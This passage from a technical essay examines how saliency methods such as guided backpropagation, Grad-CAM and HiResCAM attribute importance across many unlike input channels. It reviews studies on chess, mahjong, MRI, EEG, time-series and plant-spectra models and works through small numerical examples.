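A piece that has not moved for a while appears in eight of AlphaZero's planes, one for each recent position. If the eight planes were always identical, only the sum of their weights would matter. Suppose this sum is 0.8. The table compares three ways of dividing it among the planes.

| Weights | Largest single entry | Sum | Effect of a piece that has just arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
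| 0.8 on the newest plane, 0 on the others | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 on each plane | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1.8 on the newest, −1.0 on the oldest, 0 on the others | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

An unrelated channel with an entry of 0.3 and no copies would rank below the history planes in the first and third cases, but above them in the second. Training often favours an even split. Weight decay, a common penalty, is applied to the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.64 in the first row and 0.08 in the second. Copied facts therefore tend to look less important than they are.

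Adding up the copies restores the 0.8, but this sum applies to a piece that has stayed on the square throughout. When a piece moves, the history planes differ, and the differences give the network information about what just happened. The last column shows that the three sets of weights give very different results for a piece that has just arrived, so it is better to report the sum together with the entries for the individual planes.

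Guided backpropagation can make even the sum of the entries wrong. If u and v are two copies of the same fact and the logit is ReLU(1.8u) − ReLU(v), the gradient entries add up to 0.8. The guided entries add up to 1.8, because guided backpropagation sets the negative gradient for v to zero.

Many channels, such as T1 and T1C scans, or a mahjong hand and the look-ahead results computed from it, overlap without being exact copies. Their entries may have different units, in which case adding them makes no sense. Changing the overlapping channels together and rerunning the model avoids this problem.

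### Errors in large maps

In a large stack of channels, more entries can also be highlighted by chance. A method that wrongly highlights 1% of the 34,408 input entries of Mortal v4 makes 344 errors. If only 20 entries matter and the method finds them all, about 95% of the 364 highlighted entries are errors. Many displays always mark the top 1% of entries, so they would highlight 344 entries even if the map were pure noise.

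Each channel in a game stack has a named meaning, such as an opponent's third discard, so an experienced player can usually think of a reason why a wrongly highlighted entry might matter. If 344 errors fell at random on Mortal's 1,012 channels, about 290 channels would contain at least one. A user who called every channel with a highlighted entry important would list all of them.

### One value per channel

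People often reduce each channel to one number to avoid reading thousands of entries, and the method they choose can determine the result. The table compares four made-up 8 × 8 planes. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

| Plane | Largest absolute entry | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castling right: 64 entries of 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
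| Knight: one entry of 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rook: one entry of 0.9 and one of −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.27 |
| Noise: 32 entries of 0.04 and 32 of −0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 2.56 | 0.32 |

The knight ranks first by largest entry, the castling right by either sum, and the rook by norm. The noise plane ranks above the rook and the knight by sum of absolute values, because its many tiny entries add up.

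For a gradient map, each number answers a different question about small changes:

- The largest absolute entry is the strongest effect, per unit, of changing one entry.
- The signed sum is the effect, per unit, of raising the whole plane evenly. This suits a broadcast plane, but in a knight plane it would mean adding part of a knight to every square.
- The sum of absolute values is the greatest possible effect if every entry can move by one unit in either direction.
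- The norm is the greatest possible effect per unit of distance, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

These meanings do not apply to guided maps, because their entries are not derivatives. Averages are also a problem when channels differ in size, because a single important entry counts for less in a larger channel.

Taking absolute values also hides whether a channel supports or opposes the answer. Higgs and colleagues compared several explanation methods on a network that forecasts Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations. They used absolute values in some displays, but found that the families of methods differed most clearly in sign.

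In *Explaining hyperspectral imaging based plant disease identification*, Nagasubramanian, Singh and colleagues (2018) ranked channels in yet another way. They trained a network to detect charcoal rot, a fungal disease, in images of soybean stems. Each image had 240 channels, one per wavelength band, from 383 to 1,032 nanometres. The network classified 95.7% of the test images correctly. For every pixel, they found the band with the largest absolute gradient, and then counted how many pixels each band ranked first in. The band at 733 nanometres ranked first most often. Together, 15 bands between 703 and 744 nanometres accounted for 33% of the pixels, about five times their share of the bands.

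A few extreme pixels cannot dominate the count, but it ignores how much larger one band's gradient is than another's. Suppose the absolute gradients of bands A and B are 0.11 and 0.10 at each of 60 pixels, and 0 and 1.0 at each of the other 40. Band A wins the count by 60 to 40, although its absolute gradients add up to only 6.6 and band B's to 46. Neighbouring bands also tend to record nearly the same thing, so they may split the wins between them. The total for the 15 bands is therefore more informative than whether any one band comes first.

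Nagasubramanian and colleagues said the result made them more confident in the model because 733 nanometres lies in the near infrared, which people commonly use to judge plant health. This is weak support because they defined the near infrared as 700 to 1,000 nanometres, nearly half of the camera's range, so a band chosen at random would have had an almost even chance of falling in it. They did not report removing the leading bands to see whether the network's accuracy fell.

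## Why Grad-CAM does poorly on stacks of unlike channels

Grad-CAM avoids the problem of comparing channels in different units only because it gives no values for input channels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) to show where in a photograph a classifier finds a given class, and it does this better than guided backpropagation. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for the cat marked only the cat and the map for the dog marked only the dog, while the two guided backpropagation maps were nearly identical. Grad-CAM works less well for a game with dozens of possible moves, where a separate map for each move would be useful.

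### From feature maps to a heatmap

Grad-CAM has five steps:

1. Run the input through the network and keep the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Compute the ordinary derivatives of the chosen logit with respect to these feature maps.
3. Average the derivatives of each feature map over all its positions. The average is that feature map's weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results, and set negative sums to zero.
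5. Stretch the resulting map to the size of the input.

Let y be the logit, Aₖ the kth feature map and Z the number of positions in it. Steps 3 and 4 are then:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

The map has the same resolution as the late layer. In the image classifier VGG-16 it has 14 × 14 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the features that support the class. Without it, the maps sometimes marked other objects too.

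The averaging comes from an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which applies only to networks that average each late feature map over all positions (global average pooling) and compute the logits from these averages with one fully connected layer. CAM uses that layer's weights in place of αₖ. Grad-CAM replaces them with averaged derivatives, so it also works for networks that end differently.

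### One map for all the input channels

The first convolution adds up the input channels, and Grad-CAM starts from feature maps in much later layers. Suppose a network has one position and two input channels, and its logit is ReLU(x₁ + x₂). For both (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation, its derivative and the Grad-CAM map all equal 1, so the map cannot show which channel was nonzero.

The guided maps for these two inputs are also identical, both (1, 1), because raising either channel would raise the logit equally. But a guided map at least has a value for each channel. If the logit is ReLU(3x₁ + x₂) and the input is (1, 0), the guided map is (3, 1), which shows that the network is more sensitive to the first channel. The Grad-CAM map is the single number 3, and no later step can divide it between the channels.

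The same problem occurs with time series, where each sensor is a channel and each position is a moment. In *dCAM*, Boniol, Meftah and colleagues (2022) applied CAM to recordings of badminton strokes, each made up of six series. The map marked the same stretch of time in all six, so it did not show what distinguished a smash from a clear (a high shot to the back of the court).

One remedy is to build a network whose filters each process only one channel, so that the late feature maps keep a separate row for every channel. Such a network cannot learn how channels relate. On 23 public datasets, this change lowered the average accuracy of a plain convolutional network from 0.76 to 0.70. Boniol and colleagues also made datasets in which the two classes differed only in whether two patterns occurred at the same time in different channels. On these, a network with separate channels did no better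 than guessing.

dCAM gives the first-layer filters all the channels together in many different orders, then compares the maps from 100 random orders to work out which channel mattered. It requires a network built and trained for this purpose, so it cannot explain an existing chess or mahjong program. It also applies the same filter weights to different channels in turn, which probably suits a set of similar sensors better than a chess input where one plane encodes a castling right and another the positions of knights.

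### What averaging the gradients loses

Suppose a late layer has one feature map with two positions, where the activations are (4, 1) and the derivatives of the logit are (1, −1). The derivatives average to zero, so the feature map gets a weight of zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank. Yet if the logit is the sum of the activations weighted by these derivatives, it is 4 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 3, and the first position contributes 4 to it.

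*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proposed leaving out the average. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative and then adds the feature maps together, which gives (4, −1) in the example. Grad-CAM can only scale a whole feature map or reverse all its signs, so it cannot show that the same feature supports the class in one place and opposes it in another.

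Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM reproduces the calculation of the logit for networks that end in one fully connected layer. In these networks, the logit is a sum of activations times weights, plus a constant. The weights are the derivatives, so each value in a HiResCAM map is the total of the terms at that position. If the network has global average pooling before the last layer, the derivative is the same at every position in a feature map. Grad-CAM then loses no information by averaging the derivatives, and it gives the same map as HiResCAM after normalisation. This is true of standard ResNets, so the flaw does not affect every use of Grad-CAM. If the network ends in several fully connected layers, neither method is guaranteed to reproduce the calculation of the logit.

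To compare the methods on photographs, Draelos and Carin therefore had to use modified networks without global average pooling. The average distance between a method's map and the locations the model used was 0 for HiResCAM in all 20 classes, and between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM. These figures show how much the averaging changes the map, but they are not an independent test, because HiResCAM is provably identical to the reference.

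The team also showed online workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method had produced each map. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with outlines of the objects. People who judge maps by how well they cover the object would therefore tend to prefer Grad-CAM, even though it departs from the model's calculation. In two chest CT examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for findings in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

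Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, reached a similar conclusion using the Shapley value from game theory, which gives each player the average amount they add over all the orders in which the players could join. Cai treated the positions of a late layer as the players and approximated the logit by a linear function. Each position then adds its activations times their derivatives, whatever the order, and this is the HiResCAM value. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over positions, so it no longer gives the Shapley values of this approximation. Cai also offers a reason for averaging, which is that derivatives in deep networks can be noisy or vanish while the activations still preserve the layout of the image.

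Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients across positions can do more harm in a game network than in an image classifier, because a move is tied to a particular place on the board. Suppose a chess network computes the logit for a move to g5 as three times the activation at g5 in one late feature map. The derivative is 3 at g5 and 0 at the other 63 squares, so the average is 3/64.

| Square | Activation | Derivative | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
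|---|---|---|---|---|
| g5 | 2 | 3 | 0.09 | 6 |
| a1 | 8 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

Grad-CAM marks a1 four times as strongly as g5, although the activation at a1 has no effect on this logit. HiResCAM correctly marks only g5, but the user already knew that square from the name of the move.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a photograph classifier that could not use the lower part of an image, yet most CAM methods still gave that part positive scores. Averaging can also hide relevant objects. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes an aerial image of five aeroplanes in which Grad-CAM marked only one, and attributes the failure to giving each feature map a single weight.

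In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) square the derivatives before adding them up, so that positive and negative ones no longer cancel. But the "channels" they weight are feature maps, so their method gives no information about input channels either.

### Late cells and input positions

Stretching the map over the input assumes that each cell in the late layer describes the part of the input beneath it. This is often roughly true for photographs, because the features of an object tend to stay near that object. The assumption is weaker on a small board. A 3 × 3 convolution lets each cell draw on its immediate neighbours, so after seven layers a cell in one corner can draw on the opposite corner. The chess models that Hammersborg and Strümke studied have 20 residual blocks, so any cell in the last layer can draw on the whole board.

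A small network that takes a row of three squares as input shows what can go wrong. It has two convolutional layers that each copy every value one square to the right, and its logit is the last layer's value at the right-hand square.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First layer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Last layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM map | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| HiResCAM map | 0 | 0 | 1 |
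| Guided map | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the guided map marks the square with the piece. HiResCAM is faithful to the last layer, but in that layer the information is no longer at the square it came from.

A trained chess network could also move information between squares. For example, it might store a bishop's attack on a distant king at the king's square, and Grad-CAM would then mark the king. Residual connections partly counteract this because they carry each square's earlier value forward to the same square in later layers. A Grad-CAM map cannot show how much a given network moves information between squares, so finding out requires experiments.

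### Axes that are not space

In a mahjong model, the 34 positions in each channel are kinds of tile. In the usual order, the nine of one suit stands next to the one of the next suit, although the two tiles are unrelated. If the network halves the row to 17 cells, these two tiles can share a cell. Stretching the map back to 34 values then spreads importance between them, as though the suits were continuous. A network that keeps all 34 columns avoids the stretching, but Grad-CAM still gives only one value per kind of tile for hundreds of input channels.

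Takano and colleagues nevertheless used Grad-CAM alongside SHAP in their 2025 mahjong review system, which uses ChatGPT to put its results into words. ChatGPT cannot determine from the heatmap alone which channel made a tile important, but it could from the SHAP scores if they cover each channel separately. Takano and colleagues had planned an evaluation but did not report results. They also described NAGA as showing only its choices and win rates, although NAGA's developers had published their guided backpropagation display in 2019.

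Plant spectra show the problem with axes more precisely. In *Turning spectra into images improves plant trait retrieval with 2D-CNNs*, Lopatin, Kattenborn and colleagues (2026) used measurements of the light that vegetation reflects in 1,721 wavelength bands. They wrote the bands row by row into a 42 × 42 square, filled the remaining 43 cells with zeros, and enlarged the square to the size of an ordinary image. A standard image network then predicted eight plant traits, such as chlorophyll and water content, better than a comparable network that read the spectrum as a one-dimensional sequence.

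In this image, horizontal neighbours are adjacent bands, but vertical neighbours are 42 bands apart. The Grad-CAM map has 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers a block of 6 × 6 bands. On the original wavelength axis, that block becomes six runs of six bands, with gaps of 36 bands between them. A single important wavelength would then appear as six evenly spaced peaks, which Lopatin and colleagues call a "comb pattern". For this reason, they left the map in two dimensions and ranked the bands with integrated gradients, which gives a value for each input pixel.

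That ranking agreed only modestly with a physical model of how each trait changes the reflected light. The correlation averaged 0.16 and was highest for protein, at 0.45. The ranking could still be correct, because the network may predict one trait from another that tends to vary with it, as carotenoids do with chlorophyll.

In this study, the bands are positions. If each band were an input channel instead, and the first layer added the channels together, Grad-CAM would not give a value for any single band.

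### Grad-CAM in chess, and a mask in its place

Hammersborg and Strümke applied Grad-CAM to Leela Chess Zero models in a set of positions. The maps marked important pieces and squares but left much of the board unmarked. The researchers thought it safe to assume that the unmarked pieces also mattered to the model, and concluded that Grad-CAM was of limited use for chess. They judged this by eye and did not test which pieces the model relied on. A blank square could result from cancelled derivatives, the final ReLU, or information that had moved to another square, and they did not try to separate these causes. They also cited the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues as a reason to doubt Grad-CAM, although Grad-CAM had passed those tests.

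As an alternative, they trained a second network, the masker, to hide as much of the position as possible from the chess model. The procedure works as follows:

1. The masker reads the position and gives each entry of the 12 piece planes a probability of being kept.
2. A random draw for each entry decides whether it stays or becomes zero.
3. The chess model sees only what remains and has to predict the move probabilities that the original Leela model gives for the full position.
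4. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises the sum of the probabilities, so the masker learns to keep only what the chess model needs.

The random draw produces a 0 or a 1, and this jump has no useful derivative, so Hammersborg and Strümke used a standard approximation that lets the training signal pass through. The final probabilities are the attribution map. Unlike Grad-CAM, the masker gives each type and colour of piece its own value on each square, though the published pictures reduce these to one value per square.

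The chess model cannot use an entry that the masker has removed, which is a stronger guarantee than any gradient method offers. But the guarantee applies to a newly trained copy, because training the masker together with the full-size Leela model would have taken too much compute. The copy's input also differs from Leela's. It has 20 planes, and the four for castling rights are unused.

In chess puzzles, most of the masks kept the pieces needed for the solution. In one mate-in-one puzzle, however, the king to be mated got a low probability. Hammersborg and Strümke suspected that the model could infer the king's position because the king and a rook stood in a common arrangement. When they moved the king to a less likely square, its probability rose considerably. A low probability can therefore mean that a piece's position is predictable, even when the choice of move depends on that piece.

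The masker also receives the whole position as input, so it can pass on information through its choice of what to keep. For example, it could keep a certain pawn only when the opponent's king is on g8, and the chess model could learn to infer the king's position from the pawn. Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledged that the training seemed to encourage such unnatural codes, and that the masker might be disguising information more than removing it. Training was also often unstable, and they had to use a smaller masker and a lower learning rate.

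### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which stretches the Grad-CAM map to the size of the input and multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map, entry by entry. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, the product showed details such as the cat's stripes, which came from the guided map, and left out the dog, because the Grad-CAM map depends on the class.

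For a stack of channels, the product at channel c and position (i, j) is

guided(c, i, j) · GradCAM(i, j)

The Grad-CAM value at a square is the same for every channel. If the guided values of two channels there are 2 and 1 and the Grad-CAM value is 3, the products are 6 and 3, so the ratio is still 2 to 1. The signs stay the same too, because a Grad-CAM map has no negative values. Any difference the product shows between channels at one square was already in the guided map, including any error in that difference.

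Multiplying guided backpropagation values by the Grad-CAM map can change a channel's total, because the map weights some positions more than others. For example, if channel A has guided values of 3 and 0 at two squares, and channel B has 0 and 2, their totals are 3 and 2. If the Grad-CAM values at those squares are 1 and 4, the totals become 3 and 8, and B overtakes A. This change in ranking comes entirely from how the map weights positions, so it is only as reliable as the link between cells in the late layer and positions in the input. A broadcast plane has the same value at every square, but the multiplication still gives its attributions the spatial pattern of the Grad-CAM map.

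The product, Guided Grad-CAM, can also be zero everywhere even when neither map is. In the row of three squares above, the guided map is (1, 0, 0) and the Grad-CAM map is (0, 0, 1/3), so their product is (0, 0, 0).

### The number of channels and their variety

Grad-CAM gives all the input channels at a position the same value. The number of entries that share this value grows with the number of channels, from 3 in a colour photograph to 119 in AlphaZero's chess input. The map itself does not necessarily get worse, since Grad-CAM's formula does not contain the number of input channels, and adding a channel that the network ignores leaves the map unchanged.

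Boniol and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the number of channels. They inserted short patterns into artificial stacks of 10 to 100 series and checked whether explanation methods could find the patterns. One method applied Grad-CAM to a layer that still kept the channels separate. The table gives its results on stacks made from measurements of starlight, in the version where the classes did not depend on timing across channels. A score of 1 would mean a perfect ranking of the entries.

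| Channels | Accuracy of the classifier | Score of the Grad-CAM variant | Score of a random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.005 |
| 60 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Grad-CAM's score fell steeply as channels were added, but the classifier also stopped working at 60 channels, and a map cannot show evidence that the model has not learned to use. Up to 40 channels, the classifier remained accurate and the score fell by less than the random score did, so the maps improved relative to chance. On a second set of stacks, the score rose from 0.20 with 40 channels to 0.50 with 60. In the starlight test, CAM scored at least 0.92 at every size on a different network that kept the channels separate.

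Ordinary CAM, which has one map for all channels, scored 0.07 with 10 channels and 0.003 with 100. Boniol and colleagues had to copy the map to every channel to score it. Even if the map marked exactly the right moments, only about one in 10 of the marked entries would be correct with 10 channels, and one in 100 with 100 channels. Adding channels therefore lowers the score of a shared map because the map has no channel axis.

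All the series in a stack were of the same kind, and the team trained new classifiers for each size. No experiment seems to have varied only the number of channels while holding the model's accuracy fixed, or compared like and unlike channels in equal numbers. The case against Grad-CAM on unlike channels rests mainly on how the method works, since it gives all input channels a single map. A hundred near-copies of one scan could share a map with little loss, but a shared map for just two unlike channels, such as a castling right and a plane of knights, hides which of them mattered.

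## How well the maps identify the right channel in experiments

The 2022 study by Jin and colleagues is the most direct test of whether guided backpropagation finds the right input channel. They compared 16 explanation methods on networks that grade gliomas, a common type of brain tumour, from four MRI sequences. Guided backpropagation did well on both of their measures of channel importance, while Grad-CAM came last on one and had no score on the other. However, one measure provides little information about channels, and the other is based on only four channels.

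### Sixteen methods on four MRI sequences

Jin and colleagues used two networks. One learned to tell lower-grade from high-grade tumours in scans of real patients, with an accuracy of about 88%. Nobody knows in advance which sequences such a network relies on, so the team estimated this by setting each combination of the four sequences to zero in turn and measuring the accuracy on the test scans. From these results they computed each sequence's Shapley value, here the average accuracy it adds.

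The team trained the other network on artificial brain slices, for which they could control the right answer. A generative model produced round tumours for the lower grade and irregular ones for the higher grade. The tumour's shape in T1C always matched the label, its shape in FLAIR matched in 70% of cases, and T1 and T2 contained no information about the grade. The team then tested the network on slices where the shape always matched the label in FLAIR but never in T1C. Its accuracy was 0, so its answer followed T1C every time. With the roles reversed, its accuracy was 0.99. A correct map for this network should therefore mark the tumour in T1C and nothing else.

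The team defined two measures:

- **Modality importance correlation** compares the order of the sequences. For each map of a real scan, the team added up the positive values in each sequence, ranked the four totals, and compared this ranking with the ranking by Shapley value. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.
- **Modality-specific feature importance (MSFI)** measures how much of the map lies inside the tumour, giving more weight to the sequences that matter.

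If φₘ is the importance of sequence m, and insideₘ and totalₘ are the sums of the map's values inside the tumour and over the whole sequence, then

MSFI = Σₘ φₘ · (insideₘ / totalₘ) / Σₘ φₘ

On the artificial slices, φ is 1 for T1C and 0 for the other sequences. On the real scans, the team computed φ by setting only the tumour region to zero. Before scoring any map, they set its negative values to zero and smoothed it.

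They also ran a deletion test, which erases input entries from most to least important and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from erasing them in random order. A score of 0 means no better than random. The table gives the averages for nine of the methods.

| Method | MSFI, artificial slices | MSFI, real scans | Correlation of sequence order | Deletion test | Surgeons' rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
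| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.1 |
| Input × gradient | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| DeconvNet | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
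| Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.04 | none | 0.16 | 0.0 |

Guided backpropagation had the highest MSFI of all 16 methods on the artificial slices. But its average was only 0.49, so about half of the map's T1C values lay outside the tumour, and scores varied widely between images (standard deviation 0.21). In the deletion test, it did worse than several slower methods. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the input, did best, with 0.37. Jin and colleagues concluded that none of the 16 methods met the clinical requirements.

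The surgeons' ratings are a weak guide to these results. The six participants, five residents and one fellow, had an agreement of only 0.16, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They gave their highest average rating to SmoothGrad, which had one of the lowest scores on the artificial slices, although the surgeons saw maps of the other network. The team noticed that doctors tended to assume a map was completely faithful, and accepted or rejected the network's answer according to whether the map looked reasonable. Judging answers this way would not work for guided backpropagation, because its MSFI on real scans did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect predictions.

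### What MSFI leaves out

MSFI divides the values inside the tumour by the total for the same sequence, so it doesn't depend on how the map splits importance between sequences. On the artificial slices, it depends only on the T1C part of the map. The table shows two made-up maps for such a slice.

| | T1C, inside tumour | T1C, outside tumour | Other three sequences | MSFI | Share of the whole map inside the T1C tumour |
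|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Map B | 6 | 4 | 90 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

Map B puts 90% of its importance on sequences that the network does not use, yet both maps have the same MSFI. Guided backpropagation's score of 0.49 therefore shows that it located the tumour within T1C better than other methods did, but its map may not have favoured T1C over the other sequences.

Jin and colleagues copied Grad-CAM's single map to all four sequences, and MSFI counted only the copy for T1C, so Grad-CAM's score of 0.02 also isn't a penalty for having one map for all the input channels. Only 2% of that copy's values lay inside the tumour. Coarse resolution may explain part of this, but SmoothGrad and DeconvNet have a value for every pixel and scored hardly better.

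On the real scans, all four sequences can affect MSFI, but the team used the same tumour outline for each. MSFI had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of the whole map inside the tumour, a simpler measure that doesn't depend on which sequences matter. In practice, both versions of MSFI mostly measured location.

A method can also locate a tumour by reproducing the image, as guided backpropagation partly does. If the tumour has sharp edges or stands out from the surrounding tissue, a map that copies the scan will have high values there. Jin and colleagues did not report scores for an edge detector, the raw scan or a network with random weights, any of which could have shown how much of the 0.49 comes from the image alone.

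*Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) describes an artificial task that would expose such an echo. Each image has three channels of handwritten digits:

- Channel 1 shows a digit in all four quadrants, but it has no connection to the label.
- In half of the images, the label is the even digit on the right side of channel 2.
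- In the other half, the label is the odd digit on the left side of channel 3.

A map that repeats the input would mark the digits in channel 1, so a score comparing the map's totals across channels would reveal the error. The task was designed for a network with built-in explanations, but guided backpropagation maps could be scored the same way.

### What a correct order of four sequences shows

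The modality importance correlation compares sequences, so it is the better evidence about channels. Guided backpropagation scored 0.80, well above the plain gradient's 0.47. Grad-CAM has no score because its four totals are always equal and can't be ranked.

Four sequences form only six pairs, and each pair in the wrong order lowers the correlation by one third. Guided backpropagation's score of 0.80 corresponds to an average of 0.6 wrong pairs per map, compared with 0.4 for input × gradient and 1.6 for the gradient. A random order gets three pairs wrong on average, but one random order in six gets at most one wrong. Guided backpropagation gets about one more pair wrong than input × gradient in every five maps. This lowers its average correlation by about 0.07, which is small compared with its standard deviation of 0.27.

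The Shapley ranking also describes the network's accuracy over the whole test set, not its answer for one patient. A method that put the sequences in the same order for everyone could score 1 if that order was right. SmoothGrad scored 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.00, so it ordered exactly one pair wrongly every time. This suggests it gave every patient the same order, yet it still scored well above chance. Guided backpropagation's order did vary between maps, but the test does not show whether this variation matched differences in how the network used the sequences for each patient.

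Input × gradient had an advantage here because it estimates the effect of replacing an entry with zero, and the Shapley values came from replacing whole sequences with zero. The guided map has no such advantage, which makes its 0.80 more impressive. But if the guided map largely reproduces the input, a sequence with more bright structure could have a larger total, and that sequence might also be the most useful to the network. Ranking the four sequences by raw brightness would have been a simple check of this explanation.

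Four MRI sequences are also very different from the input channels of a game model. They are all images of the same brain with similar values, whereas Mortal v4 has 1,012 input channels. Ranking these channels means ordering more than 500,000 pairs correctly, and computing exact Shapley values would be impossible because it requires testing every combination of channels.

Evidence from games rests mostly on visual judgement. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, applied guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM to programs that play the video games Breakout and Seaquest from stacks of three or four recent frames. They judged guided backpropagation the clearest and most stable method, and it helped them find two programming errors. One program scored well, but its maps for one branch of the network were chaotic,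 and both errors were in that branch. The study supports using the maps to look for faults, but it does not test whether the maps identify the right frame, because the researchers usually showed only the map for the latest frame and had no known answer to compare it with.

### Time series with 50 channels

Some tests with known answers use more channels, though not all of them include guided backpropagation. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated 70 artificial datasets, most with 50 series of 50 time steps. They started with random series, then raised the values in a chosen region for one class and lowered them for the other, so only that region contained information about the class. They tested ten methods, including the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, but not guided backpropagation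 or Grad-CAM.

The methods usually found the right time steps but not the right series. If one series had a high value in the map at some moment, nearly all the others did too, whether or not they contained information. No method was clearly best, and many results were close to a random ranking, even though the networks classified more than 95% of the examples correctly.

Part of the problem seems to be how a network combines its input channels. In a temporal convolutional network, which slides its filters along time only, the 50 series are input channels and the first layer adds them together. This network's gradient maps had the fault just described. Ismail and colleagues then gave the same data to an image network as a single 50 × 50 picture, with the series arranged along one side. That network's gradient maps gave the highest values to the right series at the right times. The two networks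 also differ in other ways, and the team called the mathematical cause an open question.

One possible cause is that the backward pass computes the entries for all 50 series at a given time step from the same signals at the first-layer units, multiplied by different weights. When those signals are strong, every series gets a large entry unless its weights are close to zero, and training may leave the weights of useless series far from zero. Guided backpropagation uses the first-layer weights in the same way as the gradient does, so it would probably have this fault too.

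Ismail and colleagues proposed a remedy that works with any method of making the maps. They set each time step to zero in turn, recompute the map and record how much it changes. At the time steps that matter most, they do the same for each series, then multiply the two changes to get the final score. For gradient maps, this raised a combined score for precision and recall from 0.33 to 0.40 on one dataset and from 0.23 to 0.34 on another. These gains are modest given that the procedure computes a new map for every time step and for many of the series.

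### Brain signals with known sources

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, compared twelve methods, including guided backpropagation. EEG records the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp, and each electrode is a channel. The team simulated one-second recordings from 62 electrodes, placing a signal at a known source in the brain and adding noise. They trained separate networks for three tasks, in which the classes differed mainly in the signal's timing, its frequency, or the half of the brain it came from.

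Guided backpropagation located the signal well in the timing and frequency tasks. In the source task, its electrode map was among the three worst, with those of DeconvNet and Guided Grad-CAM. Its maps also remained similar when the team randomised the network's weights or the training labels. DeepLIFT did well in all three tasks, and its maps changed under randomisation, as they should.

Grad-CAM gave one of the best maps over the electrodes, the opposite of its result on MRI. This was possible because the electrodes formed one side of the network's input grid, rather than separate input channels like those in MRI or games. Five layers of filters processed each electrode separately over time, and a single layer combined all 62. Grad-CAM can give each electrode its own value if it uses a layer where the electrodes are still separate. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal warn that it cannot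 do this in the many EEG networks that combine the electrodes early.

They took the strength of the signal at each electrode as the correct answer, and some of the signal reaches every electrode through the tissues of the head. But a network could tell left from right with only a few electrodes, or use others to cancel noise, as with the suppressor channels described by Haufe and colleagues. A map that correctly showed how the network used the electrodes would then score badly. The low score for guided backpropagation therefore means that its map did not match where the signal was, but the map may still have matched what the network used.

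Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, came closer to testing what the network used. They used two networks and three sets of real EEG recordings, with 22 to 32 electrodes. They set a short stretch of one electrode's signal to zero, measured the change in the class score, and correlated it with the map's total over that stretch. They then did the same with whole electrodes. The median correlations were between 0.4 and 1 for input × gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. They were mostly around 0 for guided backpropagation, the gradient and DeconvNet, no better than for random maps.

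Cui and colleagues explained the gap with a linear model. Suppose an entry has a weight of 2. If its value is 3, setting it to zero lowers the score by 6, and if its value is −3, setting it to zero raises the score by 6. The gradient is 2 in both cases. EEG voltages can be positive or negative, so a map that ignores the input's sign cannot predict whether erasing an entry will raise or lower the score. The test evaluates maps as measures of contribution, which neither the gradient nor guided backpropagation provides, so it does not show that either method fails to predict the effect of small changes to the input.

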